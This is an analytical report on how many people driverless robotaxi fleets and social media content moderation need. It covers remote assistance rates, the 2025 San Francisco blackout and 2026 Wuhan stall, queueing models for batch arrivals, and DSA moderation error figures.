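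Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. According to McNamara, nobody had used the tool outside training by February 2026.

Tesla said its two centers are in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many operators it has. The operators also speak to passengers who ask for help, so a headcount would cover customer service as well as driving problems.

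### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3, 2026. He asked each company 14 questions, including how often its vehicles requested help and how often the help changed the vehicle's plan. None of the companies gave his office the rate of help requests, even after follow-up inquiries.

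Their reasons for refusing varied:

- Waymo described request rates as trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and its plans for scaling up. It withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles on similar grounds.
- May Mobility argued that its rate changed constantly as the technology improved, and that companies lacked a standard way to measure it, so published numbers could mislead.
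- Nuro said that details about its operations could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information.
- Aurora replied that the frequency "varies" and offered to brief the senator's staff on sensitive details in private.
- Tesla skipped the question and wrote that some answers would reveal trade secrets.

Motional and Zoox described how their assistance works but gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for leaving it out.

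May Mobility's objection about measurement is fair. Even for Cruise, the New York Times and the company gave different intervals, and neither separated sessions that a person handled from those the car resolved alone. A shared definition would fix most of this. Companies could report how many requests per thousand miles a person answered and the average time each took.

The commercial argument is harder for an outsider to judge. Competitors could learn something about Waymo's progress from a falling request rate. But companies seem willing to disclose such figures when it helps them. Pony has given investors its staffing ratio several times, and Cruise released a request rate, a share of driving time and a response time within days of bad publicity.

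Without these numbers, nobody outside the companies can calculate how busy the assistants are. A company with 100 cars per seat might have excellent software, or it might have overworked staff and cars that wait too long in traffic. Outsiders also can't estimate how reliable the assistants are. The wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin could be one mistake in thousands of answers or in millions.

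The companies were more open about working hours, which helps convert seats to employees. Interiano described 12-hour shifts at Aurora that alternate between three and four days a week. As in Goodall's schedule, four people can cover one seat around the clock, with extra staff to fill in during breaks, when specialists must leave their desks completely. At May Mobility, most agents work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. and spend 6 hours and 55 minutes on active duty, so keeping one seat filled during those hours takes about 1.2 people. The only other shift is a staggered earlier one, so May Mobility needs far fewer employees per seat than a company that operates around the clock.

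Training limits how quickly a company can add people. Cruise trained its assistants for two weeks, while Motional's program takes about 60 days, including closed-course practice and supervised work. A company with too few assistants can't train more within a week, so it has to call in people it has already trained or run fewer cars. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are in real time and will bring in more of them, move sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

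### Roadside, depot and rider support

McNamara wrote that remote assistants were a relatively small share of the staff supporting Waymo's fleet. The others he listed were mechanics, electricians, cleaners and other service specialists, security guards, facilities managers, construction workers who build depots, and professional drivers who test the technology. He described these as "hundreds of job opportunities" in the cities Waymo serves but gave no total. Many of these workers are employed by partner companies.

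Depot work depends on rides and miles, so better driving software does little to reduce it. *Robotaxi Economics* guessed that a robotaxi needs cleaning every ten rides and charging every 200 miles. At Waymo's 400,000 rides and four million miles a week, that would mean 40,000 cleanings and 20,000 charging stops. If a cleaning takes ten minutes and plugging in a car takes five, about 50 people on average would be doing this work at any moment. All of these inputs except the rides and miles are guesses. Still, the result is close enough to Waymo's 70 remote assistants to suggest that cleaning and charging could soon need more people than remote assistance if requests per mile keep falling.

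Some of this work can be automated in other ways. Lou said in August 2026 that Pony's cars could share an ordinary parking lot with human drivers and find an open charging space by themselves, so a "tiny ground team" could look after a large fleet. Peng had earlier said that Pony's driverless light trucks could use the same assistants, roadside crews, and cleaning and charging facilities as its taxis. A company that shares staff this way benefits from a larger pool.

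Roadside crews are the hardest to pool because they have to be near the cars, whereas a remote assistant in the Philippines can help a car in Phoenix and then one in Austin. Motional may send nearby field staff when a vehicle remains stuck after remote help, and Lou said that Pony's rescue crews arrive within minutes. The number of crews therefore depends as much on the size of the service area as on the number of breakdowns. Suppose a city needs ten one-person crews to reach any street in ten minutes. Filling those ten seats day and night takes at least 42 employees, whether the city has 100 cars or 1,000. With 100 cars, the roadside crews would outnumber the remote assistants several times over.

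Rider support grows with the number of passengers, because someone has to respond when a passenger leaves a door open, feels unwell or wants to change the destination. None of these is a driving error. Tesla gives at least some of this work to its remote operators and Waymo gives some to its Event Response Team, while another company might use a separate call center. The same work would then be included in one company's count of remote assistants but not in another's.

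Partnerships can change the count in a similar way. Under Pony's joint deployment model, a partner pays for the vehicles and provides local operations, while Pony supplies the driving system and operational support. As partners take on more of the fleet, the number of Pony employees per car could fall even if just as many people clean, charge and recover the cars. Huxiu's article suggested watching whether Pony needs fewer support staff for each vehicle it adds. That count would show a real saving in labor only if it included the partners' employees.

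## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. In such an event, hundreds of cars can need help within minutes, far more than ordinary staffing calculations allow for.

### The San Francisco blackout

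According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars requested confirmation faster than remote agents could answer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted from pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car might be unable to move even after an agent had responded to its request for help.

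City officials struggled to reach the company. Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's Department of Emergency Management later testified that her staff had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, and that the company complied. Waymo paused service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. It resumed on Sunday afternoon.

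The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, published these totals after a hearing in March 2026:

- More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes.
- In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car manually.
- At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire itself.

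Fortune reported at the time that Waymo had only "hundreds" of robotaxis in the city, so the figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once.

### Waymo's explanation and Koopman's

Waymo attributed the delays to the scale of the outage and the spike in confirmation requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. By the March hearing, it had added training for its hotline dispatchers and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

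Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

Waymo's own account largely supports him. Its cars could cross dark signals and did so thousands of times, so the residual error rate may have risen very little even though the flag rate jumped. But engineers had also decided that a car should ask for confirmation and that it could wait for the answer in a traffic lane. These software choices made the shortage of agents much more damaging.

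Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested several possible causes. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connection, or the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. The company might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo's account makes the first two less likely to be the main cause but is compatible with the third.

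### Why staffing for the average fails

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each request help once every 10 hours of driving makes 876,000 requests a year if the cars drive around the clock. If a blackout makes every car request help once more within five minutes, the staff would receive ten hours' worth of requests in that time. An annual average would barely change, because the extra 1,000 requests raise the year's total by only about 0.1%.

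The backlog can also stop most of a fleet quickly. If the same fleet has 10 agents who each take 3 minutes per request, they can answer 200 requests an hour, twice the 100 they normally receive. If a blackout then causes each moving car to request help every 10 minutes on average, and cars wait in place for an answer, about 750 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped after 15 minutes. Eventually about 97% would be, because each car the agents release soon stops again. In reality, the jam could also lengthen the handling time, since agents would have to find a way around other stopped cars.

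The next table compares three ways 100 requests an hour might reach 10 agents. Each request takes exactly 3 minutes, so the load is 5 in every row and the agents are busy half the time.

| How the requests arrive | Share that wait | Average wait for those that wait | Seats needed for fewer than 5% to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, at random | about 3% | under 30 seconds | 10 |
| In groups of 10, at random times | 50% | 3 minutes | between 20 and 30 |
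| In one group of 100, every hour on the hour | 90% | 15 minutes | 96 |

In the last row, the agents answer ten requests immediately, and the final ten wait 27 minutes. With 96 seats, almost nobody waits, but the staff are idle about 95% of the time.

### The batch-arrival model

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) worked out the general mathematics of this problem in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*. In their model, groups of tasks arrive at random times and vary in size around an average. Each task takes a random amount of time, independent of the others. As in the Erlang C formula, all the workers share one queue. The aim is to find how many workers are needed to keep the chance of demand exceeding capacity below a chosen target.

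When a large group of vehicles needs help at once, the backlog jumps. It then shrinks at a constant rate, set by the number of staff, as long as all of them are busy.

The researchers found that the number of spare seats has to grow in direct proportion to the size of the groups, whereas under the square-root rule for single arrivals it grows much more slowly. A simple version of the model shows why. If groups of n requests arrive at random and there are always enough staff, the number of people busy varies around the load with this standard deviation:

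standard deviation = √(load × (n + 1) ÷ 2)

When requests arrive singly, n is 1 and the standard deviation is the square root of the load, or about 2 people at a load of 5. If the same load arrives in groups of 100, the standard deviation is about 16. If the fleet then grows tenfold and each shared event produces a group of 1,000, the load rises to 50 and the standard deviation to about 158. Both have grown tenfold, so the larger fleet gets no benefit from its size.

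An earlier version of the paper, *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), tested two shortcuts. One is to multiply the number of groups per hour by their size and put the result into the ordinary formula for requests that arrive one at a time. This leads to severe understaffing because it ignores that the requests arrive together. The other is to work out the staff needed if each group contained one request, then multiply by the group size. This leads to overstaffing because it treats the staff as separate teams who never help each other. The researchers also argued that requests arriving in a rapid burst, which is a more realistic description of a blackout, have much the same effect as simultaneous ones.

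Their earlier study of remote support centers looked at a different kind of batch, in which a single car sends a set of simulated futures to many people. They assumed one-minute tasks and a 2018 disengagement rate for Cruise's cars in San Francisco. Even with 500 tasks per request, a fleet of 1,000 taxis would need no more than one operator per car, and on average fewer than 20 of those operators would be busy.

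Larger fleets need fewer operators per vehicle. For all peak-hour driving in the New York area, with 9.33 million vehicles, 100 tasks per request and Waymo's lower disengagement rate, the study's method gives about 2,710 operators. For Phoenix, with 2.97 million vehicles, it gives about 1,090. New York has about three times as many vehicles but needs only about 2.5 times as many operators.

This saving exists because the cars in that study need help at unrelated times, so a bigger fleet produces more batches of the same size rather than a bigger batch, as it would in a blackout. The model also somewhat understates the difficulty of blackouts, because it assumes handling times are independent, whereas cars that block each other take longer to free.

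### The Wuhan stall

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) put the number at nearly 100, while a traffic police officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said at least 100. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind.

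In Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger named Lu Guanggu said his car stopped on an elevated ring road and customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about 30 minutes, he received an automated message citing a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its onboard emergency system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), but the agent could only offer a refund and say that staff were on their way.

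The evidence, including the Wuhan police's preliminary conclusion, points to a system fault rather than a shortage of staff. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the most likely explanation was a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central systems. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated that the lost connection had triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had not published a cause by September, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

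If the connection did fail, extra remote assistants could not have restarted the cars, but more people on the phones and on the road could have helped passengers sooner. In San Francisco, the cars could reach the agents but had to wait for them, so more agents would have shortened the delays from the start.

Chinese regulators treated the stall as a problem for the whole industry. Three ministries met with officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations. The government also stopped issuing new licenses, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis or expanding to new cities, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026). Baidu's Wuhan service stayed closed during the investigation.

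The freeze was only partial. Caixin reported that Pony.ai had added about 250 cars in the two months to late May. San Vicente (2026) reported in July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that authorizations were again in force. In August, Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan but avoided the busiest central areas.

### Which remedies would help

A company could keep more staff in reserve, but staffing for the worst case would be very expensive. Answering 1,500 simultaneous requests within one minute, at 30 seconds each, would take 750 people, more than ten times as many agents as Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026. A smaller reserve would still help, since doubling the staff roughly halves the time it takes to clear a backlog.

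Some evidence from outside transport suggests that extra staff can be worthwhile. Daw and colleagues applied their model to New York City's Covid-19 contact tracers, who received new cases in batches. The city had hired more tracers than national guidelines recommended, and the researchers found significant benefits from the extra staff. They also found that the city might have done even better by changing when the cases arrived. A health department can spread test results over a day more easily than a robotaxi company can spread requests from cars already waiting at intersections.

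No plausible reserve of remote operators would be enough if every car in a city needed a person to drive it. Goodall estimated that about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at a typical moment. That is almost eight times the 19,072 remote operators he calculated for the whole United States, and fewer than a third of those operators would be on shift at once.

Triage makes better use of available staff. If five cars stand in line at an intersection, an agent may free all five by answering the front car first, but starting with the fourth achieves nothing. Smith argued that this is hard for a company whose system treats every car as independent. Triage can also put a car blocking a fire station ahead of one parked safely at the curb. But if most requests are equally urgent, triage mainly changes who waits, because it does not reduce the total amount of work.

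Cutting unnecessary requests reduces the work, and it is probably the most effective remedy for a problem the company has already identified. If 90% of confirmation requests disappear, the number of seats needed to handle the batch falls by nearly as much. Waymo's outage update takes this approach. In effect, engineers answer the question once for the whole fleet instead of having agents answer it for each car. The risk is that some of the eliminated checks would have caught a real mistake.

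The update also applies only to power outages, but other events can affect many cars at once. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after a fireworks display in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Fewer confirmation requests would not have recharged those cars. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter to the state.

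Delays do less harm when cars stop somewhere safe. A car at the curb can wait half an hour for an agent with little harm to anyone except its passenger. Engineers call the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set minimum requirements for this state. In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't qualify as level 4, the category for cars that need no human to intervene.

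China may soon require something similar. According to ifeng, a draft mandatory standard completed in June 2026 would require a car to choose a reasonable response on its own when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would address the suspected cause in Wuhan and the delays in San Francisco. But cars can't always pull over. At 20 feet per car, 1,500 robotaxis would need nearly six miles of free curb, and a car surrounded by stopped traffic cannot reach the curb.

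The remaining option is to have fewer cars on the road. A permanent limit on fleet size would cap the number that could need help at once, but it would also restrict service on every ordinary day. A temporary reduction would restrict service less, if the company has enough warning. Before a storm on November 18, 2026, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet and then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. The disruption appears to have been much smaller than during the December blackout, although a flood is a different problem.

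An earthquake would give no such warning. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis would handle one properly. Suspending service also leaves people with fewer ways to travel when they may most need to. During the December blackout, the city's rail systems had to cut service too.

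### Work that fell to the police and fire services

When Waymo ran short of people, the city's emergency workers did some of the company's work. Carroll said they had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which could delay their response to life-threatening calls. She testified that they had moved many of the stalled vehicles, but the SFCTA's summary confirms only that they directly removed at least two. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives acknowledged the city's position that this should not be emergency workers' job.

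Smith described first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. No company's staffing ratio includes their work. A dispatcher who spends 53 minutes on hold is doing almost an hour of unpaid work for the robotaxi service, at a time when the city has few dispatchers to spare. Training also takes up first responders' time, even if the company provides it for free. Waymo says it has taught more than 25,000 of them how to deal with its cars.

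Roadside crews are hard to scale up for such an event. If each of the 63 manual retrievals took half an hour including travel, ten crews would need more than three hours to finish, and clearing the cars within an hour would take 32 crews. On most days, nearly all 32 would have nothing to do. A company therefore has a financial reason to rely on police and firefighters already nearby, unless the city charges for their time or requires the company to keep its own reserve.

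Better communication could reduce the burden at a lower cost. City officials expect Waymo to obey emergency geofences, which are digital boundaries around areas that cars must stay out of. One geofence message can redirect a whole fleet, while a hotline call may deal with only one car. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without that information, San Francisco cannot work out how many of its own people the next blackout would tie up.

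## How many people does content moderation need?

Staff at driverless fleets handle requests from a few thousand vehicles, while a large social media platform has to judge hundreds of millions of new posts a day. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of everything users uploaded. That implies roughly 380 million uploads a day. If each moderator spent 30 seconds per video and worked six productive hours a day, TikTok would need about 530,000 moderators at work every day to watch them all. Platforms therefore scan everything with software and have people review a small part of it.

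### The path of a post

When a user uploads a post, a program called a classifier scores how likely the post is to break a particular rule, such as the ban on nudity or fraud. The software removes the post if the score is above an upper threshold and leaves it up if the score is below a lower one. Posts that score between the two go to a moderator, who can consider context the software may have missed. X describes its own system similarly.

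Users can report a post that the software left up, and the report may send it to a moderator whatever its score. Users whose posts are removed can appeal. In the EU, those who lose the appeal can go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts disputes about posts that a platform decided to leave up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

### Why a 99% accurate classifier needs 15,000 moderators

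Suppose users publish one billion posts a day and 0.1% of them, or one million, break the rules. That share is realistic for a single kind of violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that violent and graphic content made up 0.15% to 0.16% of what people viewed on Facebook in late 2025.

If the classifier is right 99% of the time about both kinds of post, it produces these results each day:

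| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million violating posts | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| 999 million harmless posts | 9.99 million | 989 million |

The classifier flags about 11 million posts, and about 10 million of them are harmless. Only 9% of the flagged posts break a rule, because harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1 and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

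A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post can review 720 posts in six productive hours, so reviewing all the flagged posts takes about 15,250 moderators a day. To have that many working every day of the week, with each person working five days, the company would need about 21,000 employees before allowing for leave.

The number of violations has little effect on this total. If violations halved, the classifier would still flag almost 10.5 million posts a day, and the company would need only 4.5% fewer moderators. Improving the classifier helps far more. If it were right 99.9% of the time, it would flag about 2 million posts, and 2,775 moderators could review them.

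Users also report harmless posts. If they reported one in a thousand, moderators would receive almost a million more posts a day, enough to occupy about 1,400 people.

### What happens when a platform moves the thresholds

A company can cut its staff by changing which scores lead to a review, even if the classifier doesn't improve. The next table shows invented scores for the same billion posts, chosen to match the 99% classifier.

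| Score | Harmless posts | Violating posts |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20,000 | 600,000 |
| High | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Medium | 1.77 million | 100,000 |
| Low | 8 million | 40,000 |
| Very low | 989 million | 10,000 |

Assuming that moderators make no mistakes, different thresholds give these daily results:

| Software removes | Moderators review | Moderators needed | Violations missed | Wrongful removals |
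|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low to very high | 15,250 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Very high | Low to high | 14,400 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Very high | Medium and high | 3,200 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Very high and high | Medium | 2,600 | 50,000 | 220,000 |
| Very high and high | Nothing | 0 | 150,000 | 220,000 |

No longer reviewing posts with low scores frees about 11,200 moderators, by far the largest reduction, but the platform misses 40,000 more violations a day. Moderators had to review about 200 of these posts to find one violation, which took 100 minutes. Removing high-scoring posts without review frees only 625 moderators and adds 200,000 wrongful removals.

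The author of a wrongly removed post usually notices and may appeal, but the company may never learn of a violation that the software missed unless somebody reports the post. A company that wants to save money without provoking complaints therefore has a reason to raise the lower threshold.

### What the European reports show

The most detailed public information about this work comes from disclosures required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms have to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. They also send a record of each decision to a public database. By the Commission's count, 99% of these decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's own rules rather than the law.

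*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use a common EU template, which cover the second half of 2025. The next table gives the companies' own figures. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were right. Precision is the share of the posts it acted on that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught.

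| Platform | Actions under its own rules | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 172 million | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 56 million | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 259 million | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30 million | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| X | 21 million | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

The platforms took these actions on their own initiative. They took far fewer in response to notices of illegal content that users sent through the DSA's official channel, about 155,000 on Facebook and 388,000 on X.

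The share of automated decisions is harder to establish. TikTok marked 91% of its database records as fully automated. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked practically all of its records as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues considered implausible because X had acted on posts the same day users created them.

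The figures on moderators' languages are also hard to use. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators with no particular language and did not explain what that meant. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English and 4% as working only in English. Some of its moderators who work in languages such as Spanish also handle posts from outside the EU. X listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

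TikTok's numbers give a rough idea of how moderators spend their time. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU in early 2026, so about 2,700 would be at work on an average day if each worked five days a week. People were involved in 5.9% of the 104 million removals, or about 34,000 a day, which is only about 13 for each moderator at work. If 9% of the posts they reviewed broke a rule, as in the example above, 13 removals would take about 140 reviews. Moderators also handle appeals and other decisions. An automation rate of 94% therefore doesn't mean that people do only 6% of the work.

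### Why the error rates are not comparable

Accuracy can be misleading when violations are rare. YouTube's software caught only 0.15% of violations but was 98.9% accurate, because nearly all the posts were harmless. In the example of one billion posts, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. That low recall on YouTube doesn't necessarily mean violating videos stayed up, since moderators or other tools may have caught them. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.

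The companies also appear to have tested very different sets of posts. YouTube's software missed almost every violation but was wrong about only 1.1% of posts, so no more than about 1.1% of the posts could have been violations. The same reasoning suggests that violations made up about 75% of the posts in X's test and 96% in TikTok's, if each company calculated all three percentages from the same posts. TikTok may have tested mostly posts that people or software had already flagged. If so, its recall would be a poor guide to how many violations nobody noticed.

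A change in how a measure is defined can look like a change in performance. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today reported 112 million removals, with 97.6% of automated decisions confirmed as correct. Under the new EU template, that 97.6% is TikTok's precision, and its accuracy is 91.8%. It is unlikely that TikTok's software became much worse, or that its users broke the rules four times as often, within six months.

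Companies can also make their error rate look lower by measuring it against all content instead of against removals. Meta stated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content on Facebook and Instagram. But it removed less than 1% in total, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, so up to about one removal in ten could have been wrong. Particle News reported that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or over 570,000 a day across both.

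All these figures depend on someone deciding what the right answer was. Meta's estimate of how much nudity and sexual content people saw on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled the sample.

### Appeals and the rule that people must be involved

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. That 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case, and many who have one never appeal. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the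 Digital Services Act*, but they had reviewed only about 1,800 cases.

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Software may therefore recommend a decision. The article doesn't set a minimum time per appeal or a standard for how closely a person must look at each one.

The number of people needed depends heavily on that missing detail. If users filed the 165 million appeals evenly over two years, platforms received about 226,000 a day. At one minute each, about 630 people working every day could decide all the appeals for every platform in the EU. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,100 people.

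Appeals also reduce the savings from automatic removal. In the threshold example, removing high-scoring posts without review reduced the number of moderators needed by 625 but added 200,000 wrongful removals a day. If half of the affected users appealed and each appeal took a minute to review, the company would need about 280 people to handle the appeals, almost half the number it saved.

Compliance with the rules on appeals seems patchy. KPMG found that auditors gave more negative opinions on the DSA's moderation duties, especially internal complaint handling, than on any others. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the law.

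### TikTok's moderators from 2023 to 2026

TikTok's DSA reports allow staffing comparisons over the longest period. The figures here come from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and Social Media Today.

| Period | TikTok's moderators for the EU |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 |
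| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| December 2024 | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

The total number of moderators fell by 41% from its peak, while the number of monthly users in the EU grew from about 136 million in October 2023 to 189 million in early 2026. The number of users per moderator rose from about 22,000 to about 51,000.

On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, or 40% of its workforce there, mostly in its moderation and safety department. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) also lists earlier cuts of about 300 moderators each in London and the Netherlands and 150 in Germany.

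TikTok's main argument is that software already does most of its moderation. Automated systems accounted for about 87% of the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was over 97%, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). If TikTok counted the same way both times, the number of videos it removed by other means fell from about 23 million to fewer than 6 million a quarter.

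Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from material that gets past the algorithms, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. The Irish union Data-CWU wrote in an open letter that the threatened jobs include people who write the rules, language experts who understand local context and specialists in the most serious harms. If the union is right, TikTok is also cutting some of the staff best equipped for unusual cases, and the share of removals that software makes doesn't measure how well it could replace them.

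### Language models as moderators at Meta

Meta's recent cuts rely on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A traditional classifier is trained on many labeled examples, while a language model can check a post against the written rule. When the rule changes, the company can edit its wording without collecting new examples.

A model like this could replace much of the human review between the two thresholds. Suppose it checks the 11 million posts flagged in the earlier example and correctly classifies 95% of the harmless posts and 95% of the violating ones. It would clear most of the harmless posts and pass on 1.44 million posts, which 2,000 moderators could review instead of 15,250. But missed violations would rise from 10,000 to almost 60,000 a day. This estimate assumes that the model is equally accurate on posts the classifier got wrong, which is optimistic because both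 may make mistakes on the same posts.

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture, according to *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that AI was doing 50% of Meta's review tasks by June and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) described the target as applying only to specific content formats.

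Going from 50% to 90% automation would cut the number of human reviews by 80% if the total number of reviews stayed the same. The workload would probably fall by less, because Meta plans to leave the most complex decisions to people. If the remaining human reviews took twice as long on average, it would fall by 60%.

### Better software, looser rules or lower costs?

The best evidence that accuracy has improved comes from Meta's tests. In one, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In November 2026 Meta said that, on average, its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Meta chose and ran these tests itself, but the results suggest that software can replace people for some kinds of review.

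The timing is less reassuring, because Meta announced job cuts six months before the overall comparison with human reviewers came out. In March, it had promised to deploy the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. The cuts, announced in May, covered 8,000 jobs, some in the teams that keep its platforms safe, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Meta may have had similar comparison results internally before the cuts, but nobody outside the company could check.

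Employees who spoke to the Guardian described the change as a mess. They complained of "skeleton teams" and of AI that removed legitimate posts because it missed nuance, especially in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Users also found it harder to get mistakes fixed. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase could partly reflect more people reporting takedowns to the group. Meta denied political bias and pointed out that users can appeal.

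Looser rules explain some of the drop in work at Meta. In January 2025 the company announced that it would allow more speech, and it later focused its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations. Meta credits these changes with reducing its mistakes. Such changes can also save a great deal of labor even if the software doesn't improve, because a platform that stops searching for a kind of violation no longer has to review the harmless posts that the search would have flagged. In the earlier example, those posts made up 91% of the moderators' work.

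X made its deepest cuts after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, eliminating much of its safety staff. APC links those cuts and Musk's more permissive approach to a rise in hate speech on the platform. Because staffing and approach changed at about the same time, their effects are difficult to separate.

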